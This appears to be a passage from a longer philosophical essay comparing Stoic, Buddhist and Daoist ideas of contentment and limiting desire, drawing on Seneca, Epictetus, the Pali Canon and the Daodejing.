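In chapter 15 of the Handbook, Epictetus compares life to a banquet. Guests should take a decent portion when a dish reaches them, let it go when it moves on, and not long for it before it arrives. He applies this to children, a spouse, public office and wealth. The exercise affects the guests' attitude while they wait more than the amount they eat. Yet Epictetus evidently also admired taking less, because he adds that people who decline even what is in front of them, as the Cynic philosopher Diogenes did, share the gods' power as well as their table.

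Epictetus also had his students rehearse loss. They should remind themselves that a favourite jug is only a jug, and that the child they are kissing is mortal. When they lose something, they should say that they have given it back, as travellers give back a room at an inn. He says that anyone who thinks about death and exile every day will never desire anything to excess. The exercises are partly meant to make people's judgments consistent. When a neighbour's cup breaks, people say that such things happen, so they should say the same when their own cup breaks, and even when their child dies.

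Many readers find this callous. Matthew Pianalto's *Stoicism*, a short introduction, defends Epictetus as meaning that Stoics will feel pangs of grief but still think clearly. The appeal to consistency remains doubtful, because a father who notices that he mourns his own child more than his neighbour's could conclude that he should have mourned his neighbour's child more.

Seneca's exercise in Letter 18 comes closest to an experiment. He tells Lucilius to set aside some days for the cheapest food and roughest clothes, and to ask himself, "Is this the condition that I feared?" The bed must be a real pallet and the bread hard and dirty, for three or four days or longer, so that Lucilius is testing himself and not amusing himself like the millionaires who played at living in paupers' huts. Seneca reports that Epicurus ate very little on certain days to find out whether he fell short of full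 happiness, by how much, and whether the difference was worth great effort. In the terms used earlier, Epicurus was trying to measure r*. He boasted that he lived on less than a penny, while his friend Metrodorus, who had made less progress, needed a whole penny.

Such a trial can show rich people that hard bread is less terrible than they imagine. Seneca goes further and says that Lucilius could bear permanently what he can bear from time to time. But a man who will return to his usual meals on the fifth day does not have to wonder where his next meal will come from. Seneca himself notes that thousands of slaves and poor people live this way every day, and that Lucilius, unlike them, will be doing so by choice.

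### Seneca on having enough

In Letter 2, Seneca writes that the proper limit of wealth is to have, first, what is necessary and, second, what is enough. He defines the poor man as the one who craves more. In Letter 16 he turns Epicurus's contrast between nature and opinion into a test for desires. A traveller on a road will reach its end, but one who has lost the road can wander for ever, so Seneca advises people to ask whether a desire could stop at some definite point. If a further goal keeps appearing, the desire is contrary to nature.

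In Letter 119, Seneca applies the same thought to Alexander the Great, who was still poor after defeating Persia and going on to India, because he still wanted more. Seneca says that people who have enough have reached an end to wanting, which the rich never do. In Letter 19, he warns Lucilius that each desire begins where the last one ends. Hobbes later said much the same of everyone, but Seneca thinks Lucilius can escape this pattern by retiring from office.

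In Letter 17, Seneca tells Lucilius that his (Lucilius's) property would be too much in a different age, but that in every age "what is enough remains the same". If so, r* does not rise as a society grows richer, and each generation that believes it needs more than the last is mistaken.

Seneca's test in Letter 16, which counts a desire as false if it has no stopping point, rules out too much. The Stoics admired the wish to understand nature and the wish to help others, and neither has an obvious stopping point. Cato says that nature makes people want to benefit as many others as they can. A desire can evidently be limitless without resting on a mistake, so Seneca needs some further reason to call the desire for money false.

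### Why a longer life is no happier

The Stoics denied that happiness is greater when it lasts longer. Epicurus had said the same about pleasure, for a different reason. In Cicero's dialogue, Cato says that right conduct is valuable because it fits the occasion. He argues that if a shoe's merit is to fit the foot, many shoes are no better than few, and large ones are no better than small. Opponents argued that wisdom must be worth most when it lasts longest, since lasting health is worth more than brief health. Cato replies that duration measures the value of health but not of virtue, and that by his opponents' reasoning an easy childbirth would be better if it took longer.

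The shoe is a weak comparison, because a person who lives another year meets new occasions, each like another foot that needs a shoe. Cato also argues that even adding more true goods does not make a life happier, because he thinks happiness is all or nothing. A man drowning just below the surface can breathe no better than one on the seabed, and in the same way, he says, people who have made progress towards virtue are as miserable as those who have made none. On this view, nobody can be more completely happy than the wise already are. But a person can be completely healthy for a week or for a year, and most people would choose the year.

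A Stoic can also choose a longer life, because life is a preferred indifferent. If she were offered a thousand more years, she could reasonably accept them as long as doing so involved no wrong. They would not make her happier, and she would not mind if the offer fell through. In Stoic theory, a short life can have everything happiness requires, but that is no reason to refuse more years.

### Acquiring a fortune with a calm mind

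Money raises the same difficulty. People who stop believing that wealth is good stop desiring it, but wealth keeps its selective value, and the Stoics set no limit beyond which more wealth lacks that value. Cato says that advantages, unlike true goods, differ in degree, which suggests that a large fortune has more selective value than a small one. Cicero writes in *On Duties*, which he based on a work by the Stoic Panaetius, that there is nothing wrong with increasing one's property as long as it harms nobody. A Stoic could therefore spend a lifetime acquiring wealth without desiring it.

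Seneca's career suggests that a Stoic could separate happiness from possessions and still be very rich. According to Tacitus, an enemy accused him of making 300 million sesterces in four years of friendship with Nero, at a time when a senator had to own one million. In *On the Happy Life*, Seneca lists common complaints about rich philosophers, including that they own land overseas and serve wine older than themselves. He answers that he is not a wise man and is attacking his own faults along with everyone else's. A wise man, he says, does not love riches but would rather have them, and lets them into his house but not his heart. He must acquire them honestly and be prepared to lose them. Seneca also argues that wealth gives more scope for virtue, since a poor man can show only that poverty has not broken him, while a rich man can practise generosity, moderation and good management.

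This last point agrees with a doctrine Cato mentions, that virtue cannot increase in degree but can widen in scope. It is also an argument for acquiring wealth without limit, because if a million sesterces give generosity more scope than a thousand, 300 million give it even more.

Stoics can reply that virtue itself sets the standard for what to acquire, including how to acquire it. When friends urge him to make money so that they can share it, Epictetus says he will if they can show him how to do so while staying honest and loyal. Cato thinks it unjust to enrich oneself at another person's expense. These rules exclude many of the ways Romans became rich, but they don't limit how much a person may acquire.

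In chapter 39 of the Handbook, Epictetus sets a limit on property. He says the body is its measure, as the foot is of the shoe, and that people who go past the measure will want the shoe gilded, then purple, then embroidered. Seneca owned far more than this limit allows. Justice sets another limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics thought a just person distributes the right amount of indifferent things to each human being, including distant strangers, and sometimes takes less so that others can have more. The entry finds no evidence that they reduced this to a single rule such as maximizing the total. Justice would have required a great deal from Seneca in a city full of hungry people, but would have given him much less reason to stop acquiring wealth if everyone already had plenty.

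These limits come from views about honesty, the body's needs and what people owe each other, not from the claim that wealth is indifferent. Someone who believed wealth was a true good could accept all of them.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether rich people hold their wealth in the Stoic way. Seneca says in Letter 5 that using silver dishes as if they were earthenware is as great as using earthenware as if it were silver. In Letter 20, in the translation at Roman Letters, he concedes that he doesn't know how a rich man would bear sudden poverty, but asks whether a poor man would despise sudden riches. He concludes that one has to examine the mind in both cases. Tacitus reports that Seneca later asked Nero to take his estates back, and that Nero refused. The request is weak evidence of detachment, because by then the fortune had become dangerous to Seneca.

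### Antiochus and the Peripatetics

Antiochus of Ascalon, who taught Cicero in Athens, thought the Stoics had gone too far. Cicero presents his views in the fifth book of *De Finibus*, which follows Aristotle's school, the Peripatetics, in counting bodily and external things as goods. On this view virtue is enough for a happy life, but health, friends and some property make it happier still. The speaker in the dialogue grants that virtue would far outweigh everything else on a pair of scales, but he sees no reason to deny that the lesser things are goods. In the fourth book, Cicero complains that when the Stoics call health something to choose but not to desire, they change the word without changing how much they value it.

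Cato had insisted that the Stoics and Peripatetics really disagreed. The Peripatetics hold that wisdom with health is better than wisdom alone, and that people are happier the more external goods they have. The Stoics deny both. They also hold that a wise man is as happy under torture as he was the day before. Cato thinks that anyone who counts pain as an evil must admit that torture ends happiness. Antiochus could avoid this conclusion by saying that the man is still happy, but less so. Most people would think even this overstates his happiness, but it is easier to believe than the Stoic view.

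Cato says that bodily advantages vanish beside virtue like a lamp in sunlight or a drop of honey in the Aegean. These comparisons fit Antiochus's position better than Cato's, because a drop of honey still makes the sea very slightly sweeter, while Cato has to show that bodily advantages make no difference to happiness at all.

People could accept Antiochus's objection without becoming hard to satisfy. In the *Politics*, Aristotle treats external goods as tools and says that tools have a limit, beyond which more of them must be useless or even harmful. He could therefore use his account of happiness to explain why people should stop acquiring things. The Stoics had excluded possessions from happiness, so they needed a different explanation.

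### Needing nothing and using a great deal

If Stoic training works, a person no longer feels that anything is missing, however much or little she has. This removes the restless wanting that Seneca saw in Alexander. Her happiness is also complete, and on the strict theory it has the same value at every level of r and for every length of life. But neither fact determines how many resources she will use, because she still selects things based on what she thinks justice and her duties require.

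Suppose someone offers the Stoic the earlier coin toss, to double or halve her ten units. Neither result would affect her happiness. She might decline because her children depend on the ten, or accept because she would gain on average and could do a lot for her city with twenty. If she accepted, she would be making the same choice as the person with linear values, but she would not cheat to win or grieve if she lost.

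## How is craving supposed to end in Buddhist practice?

A Stoic who stops longing for a mansion has changed her opinion of it. Early Buddhist teachers also thought that such longing depends on a mistake, but they expected people to keep craving even after learning the right opinions. To stop, people needed long training in noticing the mistake as they made it.

The Buddha's followers memorized his talks and recited them for several centuries before anyone wrote them down, so his words survive only as they remembered them. The fullest early collection in an Indian language is the Pali Canon, the scriptures of the Theravada school. The Buddha's central teaching, the four noble truths, is that ordinary life involves suffering, that craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst") causes suffering, that suffering can end, and that a path of practice ends it.

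### From contact to clinging

In *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*, a discourse in the Saṃyutta Nikāya, part of the Buddhist canon, the Buddha sets out twelve conditions, each of which gives rise to the next. They begin with ignorance of the four truths and end with ageing, death and grief. In the middle, contact leads to feeling, feeling to craving, and craving to clinging. In a shorter talk in *Saṃyutta Nikāya 12*, he starts with a single act of seeing. The eye and a visible thing give rise to visual awareness, and contact is the meeting of all three.

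Suppose the woman with the small, sound house walks past the mansion again.

| Step | What it covers | What happens to her |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A sense, its object and awareness of the object come together | She sees the mansion |
| Feeling | The experience is pleasant, painful or neither | The sight is pleasant |
| Craving | Thirst for sights, sounds, smells, tastes, touches or ideas | She wants to look out from its windows, and keeps going back to the idea of owning it |
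| Clinging | Holding on to pleasures, views, habits and practices, or a doctrine of the self | She decides that someone like her ought to live there |
| Becoming | Taking on an existence shaped by what she clings to | She is now a person who lacks a mansion |

Buddhists use the remaining steps to explain rebirth after death. But the translator of *The Greater Craving-Destruction Discourse* points out that a "being", as the Buddha used the word, can also be born and die many times in a day, as attachment to one desire ends and attachment to another begins. People can therefore study the process in themselves while they are alive.

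Ṭhānissaro Bhikkhu (2023), in *Desires*, a study guide by a monk who translates the canon, lists three kinds of craving: for sensual pleasure, for becoming and for annihilation. The woman might have all three at once. She wants cool marble under her feet, she wants to be somebody who owns such a house, and she wants the person she is now to stop existing. Buying the mansion would give her the marble, but it would do less to satisfy her wish to be somebody, and she could go on to want a title or a seat on the city council.

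### Where attention comes in

According to the discourse on the twelve conditions, craving ends when ignorance, the first condition, ends, because each later condition then ends in turn. The Buddha probably meant that feelings continue but no longer lead to craving. Taken literally, contact and feeling would end too, so an awakened person would see and feel nothing. But the Buddha went on eating, walking and teaching after his awakening, and in *The Traditions of the Noble Ones* he says that the enlightened one "endures both delight & displeasure". Modern meditation teachers often tell their students to work at the point between a feeling and the reaction to it.

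The Buddha also places attention earlier in the chain, among the mental factors that come before contact, so how people attend to things affects what they then feel. According to the translator's commentary on *The Greater Craving-Destruction Discourse*, practitioners should simply abandon ignorance, but they should train attention and intention and use them on the path before eventually letting go of them too.

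If the woman had this training, she would notice that the sight of the mansion was pleasant, that the pleasure had just begun and that it was already fading. She might also notice her first thought about owning the house and not pursue it. The pleasure would be gone by the time she turned the corner, and she would not have had to decide whether mansions are good.

Close attention alone does not end craving. The translator observes that the discourse doesn't explain how a monk uses concentration to end craving once he has learned it, and that elsewhere the Buddha warns that people can use it to strengthen their attachments. Monks learn to notice particular things, above all that whatever they crave is changeable and cannot satisfy them for long, so the method is not neutral observation.

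Epicurus would have asked the woman what would happen if she got the mansion, and a Stoic would have disputed her judgment that it was good. Buddhists also argued a great deal, and the Stoics had exercises, but Buddhist practice uses the training of attention for much of what Epicurus and the Stoics tried to do by argument. In *The Greater Craving-Destruction Discourse*, the monks answer the Buddha's questions correctly and in unison, and he still reminds them that his teaching is like a raft. The translator suggests that he wanted to keep them from becoming complacent because they could recite the right view together.

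### Can anyone desire to stop desiring?

In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, Uṇṇābha asks Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, what the monks' way of life is for. Ānanda says its aim is to abandon desire, and the method includes developing concentration based on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would never end, because nobody can get rid of desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery that day, and whether that desire had subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha says yes to both. Ānanda replies that, in the same way, someone who becomes an arahant, or fully awakened person, no longer has the desire to become one.

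Many modern writers answer Uṇṇābha by distinguishing craving (*taṇhā*) from *chanda*, a wholesome intention to do something. A writer for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle says the Buddha opposed *taṇhā* but made *chanda* part of the path. Ṭhānissaro cites the Buddha's definition of right effort, in which a monk "generates desire" to prevent bad states of mind and develop good ones. On this view, a monk's desire to end craving is not one of the desires he is trying to end.

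The Pali words do not divide this neatly, since Uṇṇābha uses *chanda* in *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* both for the desire that monks give up and for the desire by which they are meant to do so. The two kinds of desire must therefore differ in their effects. Ṭhānissaro calls desires skilful if they lead to real happiness and unskilful if they don't. He says that skilful desires weaken the others by producing greater satisfaction, not by repressing them. For example, a monk who has found concentration blissful has less desire for good food.

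Three philosophers argued about the paradox in the journal *Philosophy East and West* between 1978 and 1980. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), distinguished ordinary desires, the desire to be free of them, and any further desires which that second desire produces. He argued that all three are the kind of desire the seeker wants to eliminate, so anyone who desires to stop desiring will fail. But he thought the failure was useful, because seekers who really understand that they can't succeed by trying will let go of the project and so reach the state they wanted. Herman found this idea in Madhyamaka, a Mahayana school, and later in Zen.

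Herman considered replying that the desire for desirelessness is simply a good desire, but he rejected this answer because he thought Buddhists themselves rejected it. The definition of right effort suggests that early Buddhists, at least, did not reject it.

In *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980), Alt replied that people told to jump must first bend their knees, and they don't disobey the instruction by moving down first. Similarly, someone can begin giving up desires by adding one. Alt also thought that satisfying a desire eliminates it, so a person who lost every other desire would also lose the desire to give them up. This is close to Ānanda's answer.

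In the same issue, Herman (1980) said in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism* that he had meant a practical difficulty, not a logical one. He compared it to Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. John Visvader (1980), whose 1978 article had started the exchange, compared it in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"* to the situation of someone who must get rid of all his tools and buys one more, a tool-carrier, to take them away. Visvader thought the desire to be free of desire was much harder to put down than a tool-carrier, because the habit of desiring has been part of it all along.

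Ānanda and Alt seem to be right about the logic, but a practical difficulty remains. Wanting to fall asleep can keep a person awake, whereas wanting to reach a monastery does not slow the walk there. Insomniacs do eventually fall asleep, and the wish to sleep then ends. It can help to dim the lamp, lie down and think about something else. Buddhist training could work similarly if monks attended to the next breath or the next rule of conduct instead of repeatedly checking whether they had stopped wanting things. Alt describes a gradual version, in which people who resolve to live by the Buddha's moral precepts at first doubt themselves and perhaps suffer more, then suffer less as they improve.

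This shows how someone could succeed, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Visvader says it would be silly to doubt the many people who, over thousands of years, have said they gave up desire. Their claims deserve some weight, but people are often wrong about their own motives, and a monk has reasons to want to believe he has succeeded.

What counts as success also depends on which desires have to end, since an awakened person may still want things without craving them. Alt notes that if needs are desires, no human being could eliminate them all, but that eliminating lusts and cravings might be possible. Visvader adds that Buddhists use "desire" as a technical term, and he expects enlightened people still to want to drink tea, go for a walk or help others. Webster (2005), in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, also starts from the paradox, surveys the many Pali words for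 desire and finds that some desires have positive spiritual value.

### Why a mountain of gold would not be enough

Raṭṭhapāla, the son of a leading family, became a monk against his parents' wishes. In *About Raṭṭhapāla*, from the Majjhima Nikāya, his father shows him a heap of gold and silver to tempt him home, and Raṭṭhapāla advises him to dump it in the Ganges. King Koravya then asks why he left. The king says that men usually renounce the world because they have lost their youth, health, money or relatives, and that Raṭṭhapāla has lost none of these.

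One reason Raṭṭhapāla gives is the Buddha's saying that the world is "insufficient, insatiable, a slave to craving". Pali Sutta Readings (2025), a word-by-word guide to the discourses, glosses the first two adjectives as "lacking" and "not satisfied". When the king asks what the saying means, Raṭṭhapāla asks what the king would do if a trustworthy man from the east told him of a rich country that his army could conquer. The king is eighty and has just admitted that his foot sometimes lands where he didn't mean to put it, but he says he would conquer the country and rule it. He gives the same answer for the west, the north, the south and the far side of the ocean.

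The exchange is effective partly because the king himself admits that he wants more. But he does not represent people in general, since people who dislike ruling tend not to stay kings, and a farmer might well decline a second country. In the story, conquest also requires no sacrifice from him. Still, he shows that neither wealth nor old age necessarily ends wanting.

His desire grows in quantity because he would keep each country and add the next. The chain from contact to craving doesn't require this growth. It explains why a new want can follow every sight and sound. As with Hobbes's restless people, these wants may keep coming endlessly without their total growing endlessly. Herman makes a similar point about abundance. He says that hedonists can end their desires for a time by giving in to all of them, and that economic levellers can do the same for a society by sharing out its goods.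 These methods work while health and supplies last, but they don't prevent the next desire. If he is right, people millions of times richer than today's would not become contented merely by having everything they now want.

In *Rulership*, the Buddha is alone in a hut in the Himalayas, wondering whether anyone could rule without killing, seizing property or causing grief. Māra, the tempter of Buddhist stories, urges him to try and tells him he could turn the whole mountain range into gold if he wished. The Buddha answers in a well-known verse that even two mountains of gold would not be enough for one person.

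That seems to miss the point of the offer. The translator notes that with so much gold the Buddha could relieve the world's miseries and buy off his enemies, so Māra is appealing to his kindness more than to his greed. The Buddha may mean that a ruler can't make people content by paying them, because no payment would satisfy even one of them. That would be a good reply to a king who hoped to end craving with money, but a weaker one to a king who wanted to buy grain during a famine, since hungry people suffer whether or not they are greedy.

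In verses 186 and 187 of the Dhammapada, a popular collection of his sayings, the Buddha says that a rain of money would not satisfy people's desire for pleasure, and that his disciples delight instead in the ending of craving. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about a Discontented Bhikkhu* summarizes the story that later tradition attached to these verses. A monk inherited a hundred coins and thought of returning to lay life. The Buddha told him that the money would not support him, and then told him about King Mandhātā, who was never satisfied however much he had. A larger inheritance could answer the first objection but not the second.

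Verse 204 calls contentment "the highest wealth", in the translation from National Taiwan University. *The Greatest Things* (Ānandajoti, 2012) retells the story behind the verse. King Pasenadi kept overeating and suffering for it, so the Buddha taught the king's nephew a verse to recite as a reminder to be moderate, and the king recovered. Epicurus would have recognized the case, because Pasenadi was ignoring his stomach's limit, but would have been less ready to agree that pleasure can never satisfy anyone.

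### Contentment with robes, food and lodging

In *The Traditions of the Noble Ones*, from the Aṅguttara Nikāya, the Buddha describes a monk who is content with any old cloth for his robe, any food that people give him and any lodging. The monk does nothing improper to get these things, and is not upset if he gets none. When he does get them, he uses them without attachment and keeps their drawbacks in mind. He also does not think himself better than other people because he is so easily contented.

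This r* is lower than the one Philodemus set for Epicurean philosophers, who were to keep an income and a household, but it is not zero, and other people have to supply it. Monks who live on alms depend on farmers who grow more than they eat and on householders who have shelter to spare. A whole society therefore could not live entirely by begging, though it could live modestly.

In another early text, from Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Mucalindavaggo*, the Buddha says that all worldly and heavenly pleasures are worth less than a sixteenth of the happiness that comes when craving ends. Ṭhānissaro therefore says that the Buddha "never lowered his expectations". He criticizes people who find a measure of peace by no longer reaching for what seems impossible, and reports that a Thai forest master called one such state the equanimity of a cow. On his account, the monk in the ragged robe wants more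 than King Koravya does, because he wants a happiness that would leave nothing further to desire, and he has realized that money can't buy it.

### A task that someone can finish

Ānanda tells Uṇṇābha, in a formula that recurs throughout the canon, that arahants have "done the task, laid down the burden" and reached the true goal. Uṇṇābha agrees that the path has an end.

The want for awakening can therefore be fully satisfied. Once a person has ended craving, the task is complete, and more time or resources would add nothing. Awakening also takes few resources, although it may take great effort, which in Buddhist teaching can extend over many lives. The wish for money or fame is harder to satisfy, because each success leaves room for a bigger one. Stoic virtue can be completed, but a person must then go on exercising it. The writer for *Tricycle* points out that Stoics find their happiness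 in the practice itself, while Buddhists seek something beyond it and no longer need the path once they arrive, like a raft after a river crossing.

The formula covers the arahant's own liberation. Ānanda says that the desire to attain it has gone, not that an arahant wants nothing at all. After finishing his own task, the Buddha spent the rest of his life teaching other people to finish theirs. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva takes on a much larger task by vowing to free all beings.

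### Householders who get rich, and monks who are never content

The Buddha did not ask everyone to live like a monk. In *To Dīghajāṇu*, also from the Aṅguttara Nikāya, a man from the town of Kakkarapatta says that he and his friends enjoy sensual pleasures, live with their wives and children, wear fine cloth and sandalwood, and handle gold and silver. He asks for a teaching that suits people like them. Without telling them to give anything up, the Buddha advises them to work hard and skilfully at their trades, guard their honestly earned wealth against kings, thieves, fire, flood and hateful heirs, keep good company, and live within their means.

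By the last of these he means that income should exceed spending. He also criticizes people who have a large income but live miserably, saying others will expect them to die of starvation. He compares a family's wealth to a reservoir with four inlets and four drains. The drains are sexual excess, drink, gambling and bad friends, and the householder should close them.

The Buddha sets no limit on how much wealth a household may save. If a merchant earns 100 coins a year and spends 90, he will have saved 100 after ten years. His family could continue until they had 1,000 after a hundred years, and nothing in the advice would require them to stop. In a note to his translation, *Dighajanu (Vyagghapajja) Sutta*, the Sri Lankan monk Narada Thera warns that wealth often multiplies people's desires and leaves them dissatisfied. The Buddha himself goes on to recommend conviction, virtue, generosity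 and discernment as qualities that will help householders in future lives. A generous merchant might give away his ten surplus coins every year, but the Buddha recommends generosity as good in its own right and doesn't say how much a household may keep.

Monks are supposed to be discontented about some things. In *Relentlessly*, the Buddha says he owed his awakening to discontent with his own wholesome qualities and to unrelenting effort. He had resolved not to give up even if his flesh and blood dried up, leaving only skin, tendons and bones. The translator explains that contentment with robes, food and shelter is a virtue, but that this does not extend to the mind. Before his awakening, the Buddha had mastered very refined states of meditation under two teachers, and he left both because he was not satisfied with what he had attained. The translator also mentions a discourse in which the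 Buddha says monks should put up with pain and harsh words but not with unwholesome states of mind.

Contentment in these discourses applies mainly to material things, and its strictest form applies only to monks. In the list of the noble ones' traditions, too, the monk is content with his robe, food and lodging, but the fourth tradition is delight in developing good qualities and abandoning bad ones.

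Unlike King Koravya's discontent, the monk's has an end, because the Buddha tells his monks not to relax until they have attained what effort can attain, and some of them do attain it. It also uses hardly any resources, since a monk who wants to be more mindful needs only time and his usual bowl of food. The case of householders is less clear. The Buddha tells Dīghajāṇu that generosity is a mind free of miserliness and a readiness to give when people ask, which a farmer with one sack of rice could have as fully as a king. This counts against a householder who is discontented with his own generosity and argues, like Seneca, that he needs a larger fortune to practise it.

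## What did Daoist texts mean by knowing what is enough, and who disagreed?

The writers of the oldest Daoist texts thought that people's natural wants are modest and that they learn to want more through civilized life. Buddhist monks, by contrast, have to train themselves out of wanting more. The Daoist phrase for contentment, *zhi zu*, joins the verb "know" to the word for "enough", and means recognizing that one has enough and stopping there.

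The phrase comes from the *Daodejing*, a book of 81 short chapters that tradition ascribes to Laozi, a sage of the sixth century BC. Its translator Ivanhoe reports in *The Daodejing* that most scholars now think Laozi is a myth and the book a compilation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi*, people probably began writing down the sayings in the late fifth century BC, and the collection was fairly stable by the mid-third, while the Chinese states were at war. The other great Daoist book, the *Zhuangzi*, also has several authors. Tiwald says in *Well-Being and Daoism* that many scholars credit its first seven chapters to the historical Zhuangzi, who lived in the fourth century BC. He doubts that the writers of either book called themselves Daoists, so they probably disagreed about some things.

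### Having enough, and knowing it

Chapter 33 of the *Daodejing* states the idea most briefly: "Those who know contentment are rich". Seneca makes the same point in reverse when he defines the poor man as the one who craves more.

In Chapter 44, the writer justifies knowing what is enough by pointing to the risks of wealth. He asks whether people hold their name or their body dearer, and whether their body or their property is worth more. He warns that excessive hoarding leads to great loss, and promises that people who know contentment will avoid disgrace and those who know when to stop will avoid danger. A man with a hall full of jade has more to guard than a farmer whose one field a king would hardly bother to seize. But this advice gives people a reason to stop only where wealth attracts danger, so a rich man in a safe country could ignore it.

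In chapter 9, the writer says it is better to stop in time than to fill a vessel to the brim. Ivanhoe explains that the writer had in mind a vessel that tipped over and spilled everything when filled to the top. Plato and Lucretius described vessels that leak, so that no amount is ever enough, but the Chinese vessel holds water until someone overfills it. Here value rises to a peak and then falls, so going past the right amount is a loss and not just a waste of effort. In each of the four formulas given earlier, value keeps rising or levels off.

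The best-known line is the end of chapter 46, which literally means "the enough of knowing enough is always enough." It distinguishes having a sufficient amount from being able to recognize what is sufficient. The same amount of grain may be enough this year and too little next year if the household has come to expect more, but someone who can recognize enough can do so at any level of wealth. The writer therefore gives no figure for r*, and the line doesn't help a person who really has too little.

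### War horses and a small state

In Chapter 46, the writer says that when the world follows the Way (*dao*, the natural course of things), people use their fastest horses to haul dung, and when it does not, they raise war horses just outside the city. The writer then says that there is no greater misfortune than not knowing contentment. Because this line follows the one about war horses, the discontented person seems to be a ruler who wants his neighbour's land. Ivanhoe likewise thinks that throughout the book the writers trace wars of expansion and corrupt government to the greed of those in power. James Legge's Victorian translation, at Sacred Texts, includes a line missing from Ivanhoe's version, that no guilt is greater than "to sanction ambition".

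The lines about horses may be a later addition. The oldest surviving copy, written on bamboo strips and buried at Guodian in about 300 BC, includes the lines on contentment but not the ones about horses. But the scribe put the lines on contentment between a passage on leading the people and one on not conquering by force, so readers seem to have connected contentment with government from early on.

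Limiting desire is much harder for a king than for a farmer. A farmer's appetite ends when he is full, but a king who wants to be safe has to match whichever neighbour is arming fastest. The Daodejing answers in chapter 30 that violence tends to come back in kind, and that good commanders fight only when they have no choice and stop once they have achieved their goal. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a contented king how to deal with a neighbour who still wants more.

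In chapter 80, the writer describes a small state with few people, where nobody has this problem. The people own armour and weapons but have no reason to use them, and they never touch their labour-saving tools. They keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. Their food is savoury, their clothes are fine and their houses are comfortable. They can hear the dogs and chickens of the next state, yet they grow old and die without visiting it.

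These villagers' wants can be satisfied, but the villagers are not ascetics, and what is enough for them includes good food. They live better than the monk in his rag robe, and far better than Lucilius did on his days of hard bread.

Yet the villagers did not choose this life. The writer is telling a ruler what to "make sure" of, and in chapter 3 he advises rulers to fill people's bellies, weaken their commitments and keep them without knowledge or desires. A tyrant could use that advice. But the people the writer blames for wanting too much are those who already have too much. In chapter 53 he describes courtiers in elegant clothes, stuffed with food and drink, while the fields are overgrown and the granaries empty, and he calls this taking pride in robbery.

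### How names create wants

The Daoist writers have an unusual account of where excessive wants come from. In chapter 3 of the Daodejing, they say that people will not steal if nobody shows off precious goods. In chapter 32, they say that names arose when people carved up the "unhewn wood", their image for things in their natural state, and add, "Now that there are names, know enough to stop!" Ivanhoe describes the golden age behind these remarks as a time before people drew sharp distinctions among things.

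On this reading, the woman with the small, sound house came to want a mansion as she learned the vocabulary for houses. She learned to sort them into kinds, and she learned that "mansion" ranks above "house" and that her neighbours bow to people who live in mansions. After that, she could no longer see the building on the corner as just a large house to keep clean.

Tiwald puts desires on a spectrum from those that arise by themselves, such as hunger, to those that external things produce, such as a craving for the latest gadget. A strong preference for arugula over lettuce falls in between, since either would satisfy hunger. Epicureans saw no harm in such preferences as long as nobody felt deprived without the favourite food. The Daoist writers were more suspicious. In chapter 12 they say that the five colours blind the eyes and the five flavours deaden the palate, and that sages are therefore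 "for the belly and not for the eye". Tiwald takes these colours and flavours to be the objects of a connoisseur's taste. Connoisseurs work hard for their pleasures and then become less able to feel them. This happens to some people, but others find that they hear more in music after learning about it, and the chapter contains no argument against them.

On the Daoist account, a want of this kind comes from a habit of sorting things, not from a false belief that could be corrected. A Stoic would tell the woman that the mansion is not a good, and if she agreed, her longing should end. But she would still sort houses into mansions and the rest, and she would still know which kind her neighbours admire. To be rid of the want, she would have to lose the habit or never have learned it. In chapter 48 the writer says that people who pursue learning do more each day, while those who pursue the Way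 do less and less. One person can correct her own opinions, but she can't easily stop using distinctions that everyone around her uses, which also explains why so much of the advice concerns what rulers should keep out of sight.

The Daodejing is not consistent about this. To answer the questions in chapter 44, readers have to compare the value of name, body and property and reach a better judgment, which Epicurus or Seneca would also have asked them to do. People also seem to want some things without needing words for them, since babies like sweetness before they can talk.

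The account poses a problem for the view that reflection makes people content. Idealized preferences require full information, but the villagers in chapter 80 are content partly because they have so little of it. Tiwald argues that anyone informed enough to compare the villagers' life with others would no longer be one of them, since knowing about the alternatives tends to produce acquired desires that overpower the natural ones. If he is right, giving the villagers all the facts before asking what they want would change what they want.

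The sages are a better test because they know what they are turning down. In chapter 26, they travel all day and even magnificent views don't affect them. Tiwald suggests that, on one plausible reading, the sage's life is second best, meant for people who weren't lucky enough to grow up without war, schooling and profit. On this reading, sages have to use understanding to return to something like the state villagers already live in.

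### Few desires or none

How much the Daoist writers seem to have wanted people to limit desire depends partly on the translation. In chapter 19 they tell people only to have few desires. Elsewhere they use the phrase *wu yu*, literally "no desire". Ivanhoe translates it as "freedom from desire" in chapter 37, which describes how rulers who keep to the Way calm their people. Legge, in the version of *The Tao-te Ching* at the Internet Classics Archive, translates it as "no ambition" when it describes the ruler in chapter 57. Roger Ames and David Hall translate it as "objectless desire", by which they mean enjoying things without trying to own or control them.

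The opening chapter of the Daodejing is also hard to interpret. In Ivanhoe's translation, it tells readers always to eliminate desires to see the mysteries of the Way, and in the next line always to have desires to see its manifestations.

People in chapter 80 still care whether their food is savoury, so the milder readings of *wu yu* fit the book better than a literal end to all desire. Ivanhoe takes the book's message to be that excessive desire is unnatural and that people's real desires are "quite modest and limited". But ancient readers could understand *wu yu* literally, and at least one attacked the Daoists for it.

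### Xu You turns down the empire

In the first chapter of Watson's translation of the *Zhuangzi*, the emperor Yao offers his throne to a recluse named Xu You. Yao says it is foolish to keep torches burning once the sun and moon are out. Xu You replies that the empire is already well governed, so he would be taking it only for the name. He says that a tailorbird nesting in a deep forest uses one branch, and a mole drinking at a river takes only a bellyful. He has no use for the world, he says, and even if the cook neglects the kitchen, the priest does not climb over the wine jars to take his place.

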